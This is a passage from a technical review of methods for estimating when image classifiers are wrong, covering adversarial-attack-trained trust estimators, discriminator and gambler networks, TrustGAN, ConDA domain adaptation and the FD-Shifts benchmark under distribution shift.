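A simpler possible explanation is that a much stronger attack may leave very few right answers, so the training data would be mostly wrong answers instead of mostly right ones. At 1/255, PIFGSM already makes ResNet50 misclassify about a third of the CIFAR-10 images. Comparing attack levels with equal numbers of right and wrong answers at each would separate the two explanations.

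ObsNet tolerated much larger steps, perhaps because it also had to find unknown objects, while Han and Zhang tested only images of known classes. Han and Zhang's result may also partly explain why attacked samples didn't help in the Idaho experiments. The Idaho attacks were limited to changes of 0.03, close to the 8/255 (about 0.031) at which Han and Zhang's estimators learned nothing, although many of the attacks may have stopped at smaller changes.

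### Does the best estimator beat softmax confidence?

Han and Zhang's best combination, which they call SuperMentor, is a ViT estimator trained on PIFGSM attacks at the weakest level. In the published version, it averages 70.4% on ImageNet, compared with 66.7% for the steep slope loss and 65.1% for softmax confidence.

The average hides a large difference between attacked images and the rest. Attacks account for four of the nine kinds of test image. The published average also matches the detailed results only if each strength of corruption or attack counts as a separate test set, which gives 12 attacked sets, 12 corrupted ones and a single unaltered one. Averaging the detailed results separately, with equal weight for each kind of image, gives these figures for a ResNet50 primary model:

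| Method | Published average (%) | Unaltered and corrupted (%) | Attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.1 | 74.0 | 56.1 |
| Steep slope loss | 66.7 | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| SuperMentor | 70.4 | 69.8 | 71.6 |

SuperMentor's lead over softmax confidence comes entirely from attacked images. On other images, softmax confidence is better by about four percentage points. With a ViT primary model, it scores 76.3% on these images and SuperMentor scores 66.9%. An engineer who doesn't expect attacks would do better on ImageNet with softmax confidence than with a second network.

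The preprint's results show the same reversal. On unaltered and corrupted images, softmax confidence scored 77.3% and SuperMentor 75.8%. On unaltered images alone, SuperMentor was slightly ahead for the ResNet50 primary model (78.9% against 77.3%) but well behind for ViT (72.7% against 78.5%).

Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so these comparisons don't measure ranking alone. Han and Zhang tried softmax thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and compared SuperMentor with the best of them, 0.7. In the preprint, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 cut the softmax average for the ViT primary model from 71.9% to 53.8%. Comparing AUROC would avoid this dependence on the threshold.

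The most favorable evidence for SuperMentor comes from medical images. On about 100,000 colorectal tissue images in nine classes, it scored 88.5% on unaltered images, compared with 85.3% for the steep slope loss, 85.1% for ConfidNet and 72.5% for softmax confidence. The softmax figure is for a threshold of 0.9, and accuracy rose by about ten points with each step up from 0.5, so a higher threshold might have narrowed the gap. The comparison with ConfidNet and the steep slope loss doesn't depend on that threshold, and SuperMentor's three-point lead over them suggests that training on attacked images can help detect ordinary errors on medical images. SuperMentor scored lower on some corrupted images, with 64.1% under speckle noise and 56.9% under altered saturation.

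### Weaknesses of the model, or traces of the attack?

An estimator trained on attacked images might learn, as SAFE does, to recognize attacks instead of mistakes. Han and Zhang's design makes this unlikely to explain their results. Every image in an attacked training set is attacked, including those the primary model gets right, so recognizing the attack doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The same is true of each test set.

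The results also suggest that SuperMentor doesn't rely on traces of PIFGSM, the attack it had trained on. In the preprint, it scored 83.0% on PGD, 79.9% on Jitter and 78.4% on CW for ImageNet, but only 72.3% on PIFGSM, where it should have done best if it relied on those traces. Its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR images is also hard to explain this way, because those images contain no such traces.

This doesn't mean that the estimator learned the weaknesses of one particular primary model. Han and Zhang took estimators trained on ResNet50's answers and used them to judge ViT, and the reverse. The table gives the preprint's average accuracy for ViT estimators, across all nine training sets:

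| Dataset | Trained and tested on ResNet50 | Trained on ResNet50, tested on ViT | Trained and tested on ViT | Trained on ViT, tested on ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 67.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 64.9 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| ImageNet | 74.4 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 71.3 |

Changing the primary model lowers performance by at most about three points, so most of what the estimators learned must concern images that are difficult for both networks.

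The published version includes a closer test, which used a SuperMentor trained on ResNet50's answers to predict ViT's errors. On unaltered ImageNet images, it flagged 78.7% of the errors that both networks made and 76.5% of those that only ViT made. Warnings about the second group would have been false alarms for ResNet50, which had classified those images correctly.

Transfer helps a clinic that replaces its classifier, because the old estimator may remain mostly useful. But an estimator that mostly measures general difficulty will miss faults specific to one model, such as poor accuracy on images from a particular scanner. The two primary models here were also trained on the same datasets, and networks trained on different data may share fewer mistakes.

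Changing the estimator's design had a larger effect than changing the primary model. With a ResNet50 primary model, ViT estimators beat ResNet50 estimators by 6 to 9 points on average. Han and Zhang attribute this to the transformer's ability to relate distant parts of an image. But ViT was also the more accurate classifier on all three datasets, so a more accurate image network of another design might do equally well.

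### Does one attack teach about others?

SuperMentor's results suggest that what a network learns from one attack carries over to others, but this isn't guaranteed for detectors that identify attacks directly. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) proposed training a detector on clean images and one kind of attack, then using it against different attacks. The rationale is that a detector trained on some attacked images should have an advantage over one trained only on clean images.

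Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on street scenes with five segmentation networks. Their detectors use only the segmentation network's output. For each pixel, they compute three measures of uncertainty, including entropy, then average each measure over the image and also include the average probability of each class. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learns to separate clean images from images altered by a targeted version of the fast gradient sign method, which changes each color value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. Another supervised detector, a small neural network, takes the full map of entropy values as input.

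They compared these with unsupervised detectors, which never train on attacked images. One flags images with high average entropy, and two others flag images whose measurements are unusual for clean data. The outcome depended on the segmentation network:

- On DDRNet, a convolutional network, the unsupervised detectors did better. Maag and colleagues conclude that the training attack taught little there about the others.
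- On the transformers SETR and SegFormer, the supervised detectors did clearly better, especially the logistic regression.
- On DeepLabv3+, another convolutional network, the supervised detectors often had the highest scores, but the entropy threshold was already good.

Strong attacks weren't always easier to detect. On DeepLabv3+, all the detectors did poorly against a multi-step untargeted attack. It often made the network assign large areas to a few classes with little uncertainty, so the measurements looked normal. A detector trained only on attacks that raise uncertainty has no basis for flagging such an image.

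These experiments don't contradict SuperMentor's, because detecting an attack is a different task from predicting an error. But they show that training a detector on a single attack can work poorly when the detector learns the traces of that attack.

### Later studies

Two studies from 2026 also use several kinds of error, but neither repeats the comparison between those kinds. In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) argues that training on attacked images from the start is unstable, and proposes starting with ordinary errors, adding rotated, shifted and noisy images after ten passes, and adding attacked images after twenty. The last stage mixes 50% ordinary, 30% attacked and 20% otherwise altered images.

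The results give little support for the schedule. Three runs on CIFAR-10 reached AUROCs of 90.9%, 96.2% and 50.0%, so one did no better than chance, and the schedule was not compared with any others. Softmax confidence scored 50.5% in these tests, but Corbière and colleagues measured about 91% on the same dataset, which suggests a fault in the evaluation.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, recreated the three kinds of error for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. They trained estimators on a mix of unaltered, corrupted and attacked images to label each prediction as correct, an ordinary error, a corruption error or an attack error. Their own estimator first converts CLIP's internal features into 49,152 more interpretable ones and uses the 300 most active. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 93.9%, compared with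 91.7% for SuperMentor and 87.1% for the steep slope loss.

Recognizing attacks could raise scores in this pooled test, since the model is more likely to misclassify attacked images than clean ones. The scores are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes than results from Han and Zhang's separate test sets. SuperMentor was much better at detecting errors than at identifying their type. On average, it correctly identified only 62.7% of the cases in each of the four categories.

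The comparison bears on Han and Zhang's conclusion that the source of the errors matters more than the loss. They inferred this after training SuperMentor on attacked images but the steep slope and ConfidNet estimators on ordinary ones. The steep slope estimator in Ma and colleagues' tests also predicts the kind of error, so its training must have included all three kinds. SuperMentor still led by almost five points, which suggests that its advantage doesn't come from attacked training images alone.

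## What changes when the training signal comes from an opposing network?

An attack such as the fast gradient sign method follows a fixed rule. An opposing network learns instead. It trains alongside another network, and each improves in response to the other. Researchers have tried four designs of this kind, and they differ in what the opponent does and which network has to respond:

| Opposing network | What it learns to do | What the other side learns | Is the primary model frozen? |
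|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator | Tell the primary model's label maps from human ones | The primary model produces more realistic maps | No |
| Gambler | Bet on the pixels that the primary model gets wrong | The primary model leaves fewer errors to bet on | No |
| Generator | Create inputs that make the primary model confident | The primary model becomes unsure about such inputs | No |
| Domain discriminator | Tell from a confidence map which setting an image came from | The trust estimator produces similar maps in both settings | Yes |

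Only the last design trains a trust estimator for a finished model. The other three change the primary model as well.

### Reading a discriminator's output as confidence

Labeling every pixel of an image by hand is expensive, so Hung, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Learning for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, trained a segmentation network on a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. They used the network's own predictions as labels for the unlabeled images, and used a discriminator to determine which predictions to trust.

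The segmentation network gives each pixel a probability for every class. The discriminator receives either one of these probability maps or a human label map in the same format, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For each pixel, it outputs D, the probability that the map is a human one. Its loss is

- −log D for each pixel of a human map
- −log(1 − D) for each pixel of a predicted map

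The segmentation network minimizes

cross-entropy + λ × (sum of −log D over the pixels of its own map)

The second term falls when the discriminator mistakes predictions for human labels. Hung and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on labeled images. Unlabeled images have no cross-entropy term to keep the predictions accurate, so they reduced λ to 0.001 for those. After 5,000 training steps, the network also learned from its own predictions on unlabeled images, but only for pixels where D was above 0.2.

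High values of D do pick out reliable pixels. These are the results on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of real streets:

| Threshold on D | Pixels accepted (%) | Errors among accepted pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 7.35 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 31 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 0.06 |

But D is not the probability that a pixel is right, since the other 64% of pixels have a D of 0.1 or less and about 89% of them are right too. The comparison also leaves out softmax confidence, which might do just as well on the easiest third of the pixels, such as those in the middle of a road.

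The discriminator's loss explains why D is hard to interpret. Suppose the discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and predicted maps, and a certain pattern occurs with frequency p_real in the human maps and p_model in the predicted ones. Its average loss on that pattern is proportional to

−p_real × log D − p_model × log(1 − D)

This is lowest where p_real/D equals p_model/(1 − D), which gives

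D = p_real / (p_real + p_model)

A pattern that is three times as common in human maps as in predicted ones gets a D of 0.75. If the primary model improves until the pattern is equally common in both, D falls to 0.5. The discriminator therefore becomes less informative about the primary model as that model improves. If the primary model reproduced the human labels exactly, the best possible discriminator would give every pixel 0.5.

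A pattern can also be common in human-labeled maps but wrong for a particular image. Hung and colleagues' discriminator receives the label map without the image. If the segmentation network returned a correct map of a different street, many pixels would be wrong, but the discriminator would have no basis for giving it a low score. Its score measures how much a prediction looks like a label map, which is only loosely related to whether the prediction is correct.

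Xu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *PCA*, raise the related objection, in work on medical images, that the discriminator is trained to treat every predicted pixel as fake, even the correct ones. They also argue that the segmentation network can fool the discriminator simply by making its probabilities more extreme. Their own discriminator judges patches instead of single pixels and receives a blend of the image and the label map. This lets it check the map against the image, but it still learns to tell human maps from predicted ones rather than right answers from wrong ones.

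The scores did help with training. Hung and colleagues measured segmentation quality by intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and correct regions by the total area that the two cover. If a predicted region of 80 pixels and a correct region of 100 share 60 pixels, IoU is 60/120, or 50%. Mean IoU averages this over the classes. With one eighth of the PASCAL VOC labels, the results were as follows:

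| Training | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 66.0 |
| With the adversarial term | 67.6 |
| With the adversarial term and all predicted labels | 67.2 |
| With the adversarial term and predicted labels where D is above 0.2 | 69.5 |
| With selected predicted labels but no adversarial term | 65.7 |

Training on every prediction slightly hurt performance, while training on only the selected ones improved it by about two points. The selection worked only when the segmentation network was competing against the discriminator. Without that competition, the discriminator can probably recognize predicted maps from superficial cues, so its score D carries little information. If the discriminator can't distinguish predicted maps from real ones at all, D is 0.5 everywhere and carries no information.

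### A gambler that bets on mistakes

Human label maps contain only zeros and ones, so a segmentation network can make its maps look more human by moving its probabilities toward zero and one. Hung and colleagues considered this problem and tried softening the human maps, but it made no difference to their results. Samson, van Noord and colleagues (2019), in *I Bet You Are Wrong*, looked at the effect on confidence and found a large one. They trained the same segmentation network on Cityscapes in four ways and measured its average softmax confidence on held-out images:

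| Training | Average softmax confidence (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 90.7 |
| With a discriminator | 98.4 |
| With EL-GAN | 98.9 |
| With a gambler | 91.4 |

EL-GAN also uses a discriminator, but it compares the discriminator's internal features for predicted and human maps. Both kinds of discriminator pushed the network toward near-certainty. Better accuracy doesn't explain this, because the network trained with a gambler was the most accurate of the four, yet its confidence barely rose.

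The gambler is Samson and colleagues' replacement for the discriminator. It receives the image and the predicted map, and places a bet on each pixel. Its winnings are

sum over pixels of bet × (−log TCP)

where −log TCP is the pixel's cross-entropy loss, so the gambler wins most by betting on pixels where the correct class has a low probability. (The published formula also divides by the number of pixels.) The gambler maximizes its winnings, and the segmentation network minimizes its ordinary cross-entropy plus those winnings. The published loss for the segmentation network has a minus sign in front of the winnings. This fits the paper's description only if the winnings count as a negative number.

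The gambler could win without limit by betting more on every pixel, so it has a fixed budget for each image. It first outputs a number g between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The bet is then

(g + β) / (sum of g + β over all pixels)

The bets in each image add up to one. Samson and colleagues set β to 0.02 on Cityscapes, so the largest possible bet is 1.02/0.02 = 51 times the smallest. This limit stops the gambler from staking everything on a single pixel of a large image.

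Suppose an image has four pixels with TCPs of 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90. Their losses are 2.30, 0.69, 0.11 and 0.11. With equal bets, the gambler wins 0.80. If it sets g to 1 for the worst pixel and 0 for the others, it puts 94% of its budget on that pixel and wins 2.19. Also setting g to 1 for the pixel with a TCP of 0.50 would cut its winnings to 1.47. The best strategy is always to set g to 1 where the expected loss is above the gambler's average winnings and 0 elsewhere, so an ideal gambler sorts pixels into two groups instead of grading them.

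This game discourages false confidence. If the segmentation network is wrong and gives the correct class a probability of 0.4, its loss on that pixel is 0.92. With a probability of 0.01, the loss would be 4.6, and a large bet would increase it further. The gambler also evaluates each pixel in context, so the segmentation network gets feedback about implausible shapes as well as individual pixels.

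Samson and colleagues tested two segmentation networks, U-Net and PSPNet. The table gives mean IoU in percent:

| Training | Cityscapes, U-Net | Cityscapes, PSPNet | CamVid, PSPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 52.7 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Focal loss | 56.2 | 71.5 | 70.8 |
| With a discriminator | 56.3 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| With EL-GAN | 55.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |
| With a gambler | 57.9 | 73.1 | 72.1 |

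Training with the gambler gave the best results on Cityscapes. On CamVid, it produced the most accurate outlines but a slightly lower IoU than cross-entropy alone. With PSPNet, the differences between the gambler and cross-entropy were less than a point.

These figures measure how well the primary model segments images, not how well the bets predict its errors. The evidence on the bets is mainly example images, in which the gambler bets on a badly shaped building, a strange patch inside a car and some borders between classes. Samson and colleagues also noticed that it sometimes bets where the primary model's own probabilities are uncertain, but softmax confidence already provides that information.

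The bets would also be awkward to use as trust scores for comparing images, because the gambler places the same total bet on an image with one wrong pixel as on an image where half the pixels are wrong. A pathologist could use the bets to decide where to look within a tissue image, but not to choose which images to look at. Engineers could freeze the primary model and train a gambler on its errors, but the training would then no longer be adversarial, and the gambler would be an ordinary trust estimator with an unusual loss.

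### TrustGAN trains the primary model to doubt

In the gambling game, all the errors come from real images. *TrustGAN* (du Mas des Bourboux, 2022) instead trains an opposing generator to turn random numbers into images that make the primary model confident. The primary model learns to be unsure about these images while continuing to learn its normal task.

The generator's main loss is −log of the primary model's highest class probability, so the loss is low when the primary model is nearly certain of any class. Two further loss terms encourage variety. One falls as the generated images differ more from each other, and the other falls as the primary model's outputs for those images differ more. Without these terms, the generator could keep producing the same image that the primary model classifies confidently.

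The primary model has two losses:

- ordinary cross-entropy on real training images
- the average of −log(probability) over all classes on generated images, which is lowest when every class has the same probability

Suppose a digit classifier gives a generated image a probability of 0.91 for "5" and 0.01 for each of the other nine digits. The generator's main loss is only 0.09. The primary model's loss is 4.15, compared with 2.30 if it had given every digit 0.1. (These figures leave out constant factors in the published losses.)

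The resulting trust score is softmax confidence on a new scale. With n classes, it is

(softmax confidence − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

so a random guess scores 0 and certainty scores 1.

In the experiments, one classifier learned handwritten digits from MNIST and another learned to recognize types of radio signal. The table shows how they treated inputs from outside their training classes:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Average confidence, standard training | Average confidence, TrustGAN | Accepted at 0.9, standard training (%) | Accepted at 0.9, TrustGAN (%) |
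|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Clothing | 0.84 | 0.03 | 57 | 0.1 |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 28 | 0.2 |
| Radio signals | New signal types | 0.93 | 0.01 | 81 | 0.0 |

This is a large improvement, and accuracy on familiar data stayed about the same, at 99% for digits and 98% for radio signals. None of the unfamiliar data appeared in training. But clothing and animals look very different from digits, so handwritten letters would have been a harder test.

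On familiar inputs, TrustGAN training did not make the classifier's confidence better at separating correct predictions from mistakes. When du Mas des Bourboux set the confidence threshold so that 90% of all familiar test inputs were both classified correctly and accepted, accepted errors made up 0.019% of the digits with standard training and 0.020% with TrustGAN. For radio signals, the figures were 0.057% and 0.070%. At a fixed threshold of 0.9, fewer errors were accepted with TrustGAN, but the classifier was also less confident in general.

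The losses don't check whether a generated image is unfamiliar. If the generator drew a convincing 7, the primary model would be trained to be sure about real sevens and unsure about a generated one that looked the same. To reduce this risk, du Mas des Bourboux recommends a generator much smaller than the primary model. The training also reuses earlier versions of the generator 10% of the time, so the primary model keeps encountering old attacks.

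TrustGAN changes the primary model's weights and needs its gradients, so it can't simply be attached to a finished model. A clinic that rents its classifier couldn't use TrustGAN, and one that owns its classifier would have to retest it after retraining before relying on it. TrustGAN adds no work once the system is in use, because engineers can discard the generator after training.

### ConDA hides the domain from a discriminator

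In the fourth design, ConDA, the primary model stays frozen and the trust estimator is trained against the opposing network. Corbière and colleagues developed ConDA for domain adaptation, which takes a model trained in one setting, the source domain, and adjusts it to another, the target domain. Their main source domain is a set of 24,966 scenes from the video game GTA5, where labels are easy to produce because a computer draws the scenes. The target domain is the 2,975 training photographs of Cityscapes, without their labels.

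They improve the segmentation network by self-training:

1. Train a segmentation network on the game images with an existing adaptation method.
2. Freeze it, run it on the photographs and keep the predictions that seem most likely to be right.
3. Train a new segmentation network on the game labels and on these predictions, called pseudo-labels.

A wrong pseudo-label teaches the new network a mistake, so in the second step ConDA selects pseudo-labels using a version of ConfidNet that gives every pixel a trust score. This version learns from the game images, which have correct labels.

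The estimator's scores may be unreliable on photographs, which it has never had labels for. Corbière and colleagues therefore add a discriminator. It receives only the map of trust scores for an image and outputs D, the probability that the image came from the game. The two networks train in turn, with these losses:

- discriminator: average of −log D over game images + average of −log(1 − D) over photographs
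- trust estimator: average squared error on TCP over game images + λ × average of −log D over photographs

The last term falls when the score maps for photographs look like those for game images. With λ set to 0.001, the opposing network has only a small influence.

The table gives mean IoU on Cityscapes for different ways of choosing the pseudo-labels. The multi-scale version of ConfidNet combines features at several sizes, because street scenes contain both near and distant objects. The softmax result comes from Corbière's thesis.

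| Choice of pseudo-labels | Mean IoU (%) |
|---|---|
| No self-training | 45.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 49.0 |
| ConfidNet | 47.6 |
| Multi-scale ConfidNet | 48.5 |
| ConfidNet with discriminator | 49.0 |
| Multi-scale ConfidNet with discriminator (ConDA) | 49.9 |

In the table, the discriminator adds 1.4 points to both versions of ConfidNet, though the accompanying text gives 0.8 for the multi-scale version. Without the discriminator, both versions do worse than softmax confidence, so training a second network was worthwhile here only with adversarial supervision.

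The gain is still small, and the table gives one figure per method without showing how much results vary between runs. However, ConDA also beat softmax confidence by 0.5 to 1.3 points in four other comparisons with different datasets or adaptation methods.

Mean IoU measures how well the new segmentation network performs, so it tests the trust scores only indirectly. Corbière and colleagues also compared the pseudo-labels themselves. When ConDA and softmax confidence kept the same share of pixels, between 70% and 90%, more of the pseudo-labels kept by ConDA were correct. The researchers didn't repeat this comparison without the discriminator, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the adversarial term.

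### Should confidence look the same in both settings?

ConDA's discriminator rewards the estimator for being equally confident in both domains. But a segmentation network trained on game images will usually make more mistakes on photographs, so a good trust estimator should be less confident on photographs on average.

Suppose the primary model is right on 90% of pixels in the source domain and 60% in the target domain. If the discriminator can't tell the score maps apart, any given threshold accepts about the same share of pixels in both. With a threshold that accepts 90%, the best possible outcome per 100 pixels is:

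| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 60 |
| Accepted answers | 90 | 90 |
| Fewest possible errors among accepted answers | 0 | 30 |

At least a third of the accepted target pixels are wrong, even if the estimator ranks every right answer above every wrong one. The same could happen with the clinic's tissue classifier, which is right on 94.0% of familiar images and 73.9% of images from new sites. If the system accepted 94% of the images in each group, the classifier would be wrong on at least 21% of the accepted images from new sites.

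The threshold causes the harm here, because with the same perfect ranking the system could accept 60% of the target pixels without any errors. Raising all the target scores without changing their ranking makes the two sets of maps more alike. This may be why ConDA can choose better pseudo-labels even though its assumption is doubtful. The comparison of pseudo-labels kept a fixed share of pixels, so it didn't depend on a threshold from the source domain. A system in a car or clinic that applies a threshold set on familiar data to new data is still exposed to this harm.

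The ranking could also get worse. The adversarial term contains no information about which target predictions are right, so the estimator can satisfy it as easily by raising the scores of wrong predictions as by raising those of right ones. The estimator learns how to rank target pixels only from the source labels.

Whether alignment helps depends on why the scores differ. Suppose the average trust score falls from 0.9 on game images to 0.6 on photographs. If the primary model is still right on 90% of the photographs' pixels, the estimator is reacting to a harmless change in appearance, and alignment corrects this. But if the primary model is right on only 60%, the lower scores are accurate, and alignment removes a valid warning. Without labels from the target domain, engineers can't be sure which case they are in.

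### Work on confidence after domain adaptation

Several researchers have since described this conflict, although none of the studies below directly tests ConDA's alignment of confidence maps. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, notes that domain adaptation tends to improve accuracy but make confidence estimates worse. Accuracy usually remains lower in the target domain than in the source domain, so a confidence estimate based on source data is too high. Penso's method first estimates the model's accuracy in the target domain, then calibrates its confidence to match. In the example above, an accurate estimate would bring the average confidence on target pixels close to 0.6, whereas ConDA's discriminator would push it toward 0.9.

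*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of methods for detecting objects in new settings, finds a similar gap in adversarial adaptation. These methods usually align a detector's internal features, but their loss doesn't control calibration, so confidence can drift in the target domain. ConDA trains confidence directly, but only the source images provide correct targets for it.

Some methods address unreliable confidence while adapting a detector to a new domain. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Balancing Between Self-Training and Adversarial Learning* (2023) estimates a detector's uncertainty from how much its boxes and class confidence vary when it processes the same image several times. It uses this uncertainty to select pseudo-labels, and applies adversarial alignment to regions where that uncertainty is relatively high. *Cross Domain Object Detection via Multi-Granularity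 Confidence Alignment based Mean Teacher* (2024) tries to align the detector's confidence with its accuracy instead of with its confidence in another domain. On foggy street scenes, the detector's classifications were right 93.6% of the time when its confidence was above 0.8.

### An opponent that estimates the drop in accuracy

Engineers who know how much accuracy has fallen in the target domain can lower the share of answers they accept. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, estimate this drop from unlabeled data using an opposing network called a critic. The critic learns to agree with the primary model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target data.

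The critic represents a pessimistic guess about the correct labels. If a simple critic can match the primary model on familiar data and contradict it on much of the new data, the familiar data can't rule out that the critic is right. If no such critic exists, the primary model's answers are probably safer. This gives an upper limit on the error rate in the target domain:

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source) + a margin for sample size

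Suppose the primary model is wrong on 10% of source inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 35% of target inputs. Ignoring the margin, the target error is at most 10 + (35 − 2) = 43%. In the worst case, only 57% of the answers are correct, so an engineer who had been accepting 90% of them could lower that share to 57%. The critic doesn't identify which 57% to accept, so the engineer would still need a trust estimator to rank the answers.

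The limit assumes that the critic can find at least as large a gap in disagreement as the one between the primary model and the correct labels. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that some assumption is unavoidable, because no method can bound the error under every possible shift. Theirs held in nearly all of their tests, which included drops in accuracy of up to 70%. Earlier methods for estimating accuracy from unlabeled data were good on average but were most likely to overestimate accuracy when it had fallen furthest.

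The critic's two goals conflict when source and target inputs look alike, since it has to agree and disagree with the primary model on nearly the same inputs. To address this, Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, train networks to tell the domains apart and use them to estimate where the domains overlap, which improved the estimates of target performance. They use signs of the domain as evidence about how far to trust the primary model, whereas ConDA trains its estimator to remove those signs.

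An opposing network can also flag individual answers. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) describes a separate "check model" whose internal features are similar in both domains. The check model is trained to disagree with the primary model as much as possible, and the system flags an error wherever their answers differ. The adversarial training applies to the check model, so the primary model can stay frozen.

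In four tests on digits and objects, this method detected errors with an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.99 for primary models with standard training. F1 is high only when the system catches most errors and most of its warnings are correct. However, a high score is easy to get when errors are common. If a primary model were wrong on 80% of the target inputs, a system that flagged every answer would have an F1 score of 0.89 without telling right answers from wrong ones. AUROC would be a better test of whether the check model can do this.

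## How well do trust estimates hold up when the data change?

A trust estimator is a model fitted to old data, so it can be wrong on new data, just as the primary model can. Suppose the clinic's estimator has learned that the classifier fails more often on images from the newer of two scanners. If the clinic buys a third scanner, the estimator has no examples of how the classifier performs on images from that scanner. The trust scores for those images will depend on which of the two older scanners' images they resemble.

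The two networks can also fail together. A new dye might cause the classifier to compute almost the same internal features for a tumor as for healthy tissue. An estimator that uses those features has learned that the classifier is usually right about such samples, so it gives the wrong answer a high score. The tissue classifier is wrong on 26.1% of images from new sites. If the estimator missed a tenth of those errors, 2.6% of images from these sites would get a wrong answer with a high trust score, and if it missed half of them, 13% would.

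Softmax confidence has the same weaknesses, because it also comes from a network trained on the old data. An engineer therefore needs to know whether the second network is still better than softmax confidence after the data change.

### One benchmark for every kind of failure

FD-Shifts, the benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, makes this comparison for many kinds of shift. They built it because four research fields were testing trust scores in ways that nobody could compare:

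- Misclassification detection, another name for failure prediction, usually relies on AUROC and familiar data. A method that changes the classifier also changes the errors, so this test can't compare it fairly with other methods.
- Selective classification measures the error rate among accepted answers, again mostly on familiar data.
- Uncertainty quantification often uses measures that mix ranking with calibration and apply only to probabilities.
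- OOD detection tests only whether a score separates familiar inputs from new classes.

Before Jaeger and colleagues scored all methods by AURC on the same data, researchers had never compared ConfidNet with some very similar methods from other fields. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's errors on images from familiar classes, so those tests measure only how well a score ranks correct answers on familiar classes above answers on new ones.

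The benchmark has six training sets: the tissue images (CAMELYON-17), wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), ImageNet photographs grouped into broad categories (BREEDS), CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The corruption shifts apply 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The new classes come from another dataset or were held out of training.

Besides softmax confidence and ConfidNet, the methods include entropy, MC Dropout and two scores from out-of-distribution detection. One score is the largest raw output before the softmax, and the other measures how far an image's features are from those of the training classes. Two other methods train the classifier to produce its own confidence score. One of them, Deep Gamblers, has no opposing network and lets the classifier assign some of its probability to abstaining instead of to a class.

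### ConfidNet and softmax confidence, shift by shift

Each cell gives the AURC of softmax confidence and then that of ConfidNet, multiplied by 1,000. Lower is better.

| Test images | Tissue | iWildCam | BREEDS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10.1 / 5.0 | 62.3 / 143 | 8.2 / 8.3 | 70.2 / 72.7 | 5.6 / 5.3 | 4.9 / 4.8 |
| Corrupted | – | – | – | 289 / 290 | 93.0 / 88.8 | – |
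| Sub-class shift | 143 / 132 | 69.5 / 144 | 175 / 176 | 230 / 232 | – | – |
| New classes, near | – | 217 / 214 | – | 312 / 321 | 226 / 224 | 132 / 132 |
| New classes, house numbers | – | – | – | 533 / 552 | 429 / 427 | – |
| New classes, Tiny ImageNet | – | – | – | 321 / 285 | 198 / 197 | 55.7 / 55.8 |

AURC rises under a shift partly because the classifier makes more errors, so the fair comparison is between the two numbers in a cell. ConfidNet does better in 10 comparisons, worse in 12, and ties in one, counting two more SVHN tests much like the last one.

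Corrupting the images has little effect on how the methods rank. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet is slightly ahead on familiar images and remains ahead on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-100, it is slightly behind on familiar images and tied on corrupted ones.

ConfidNet gives mixed results under sub-class shift. On tissue from new sites, its AURC is 8% lower than that of softmax confidence, compared with 50% lower on familiar tissue, so it loses most of its relative advantage. These results varied so much between training runs that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten runs. On iWildCam, ConfidNet's AURC is twice that of softmax confidence under the shift, but it was already more than twice as high on familiar photographs, so the shift can't be the main reason for its poor result there.

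With new classes, the two scores are usually within about 4% of each other. ConfidNet is clearly better only for the CIFAR-100 classifier tested on Tiny ImageNet, where its AURC is 11% lower.

None of the other methods beat softmax confidence across the whole range either. Softmax confidence, counting the version averaged over dropout runs, was the best score or close to it on all familiar data and under every kind of shift except new classes, for both convolutional and transformer classifiers. The OOD scores did best on new classes far from the training data, such as house numbers shown to an animal classifier, but were usually worse than softmax confidence on corrupted images and sub-class shifts.

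Confidence scores that did well on familiar data sometimes did poorly on new data. Deep Gamblers' own confidence score had the best (lowest) AURC on familiar tissue, 4.1, but on tissue from new sites its AURC was 218, compared with 143 for softmax confidence. Averaging over dropout runs usually helped the convolutional classifiers, but on tissue from new sites it raised the transformer's AURC from 62.5 to 304.

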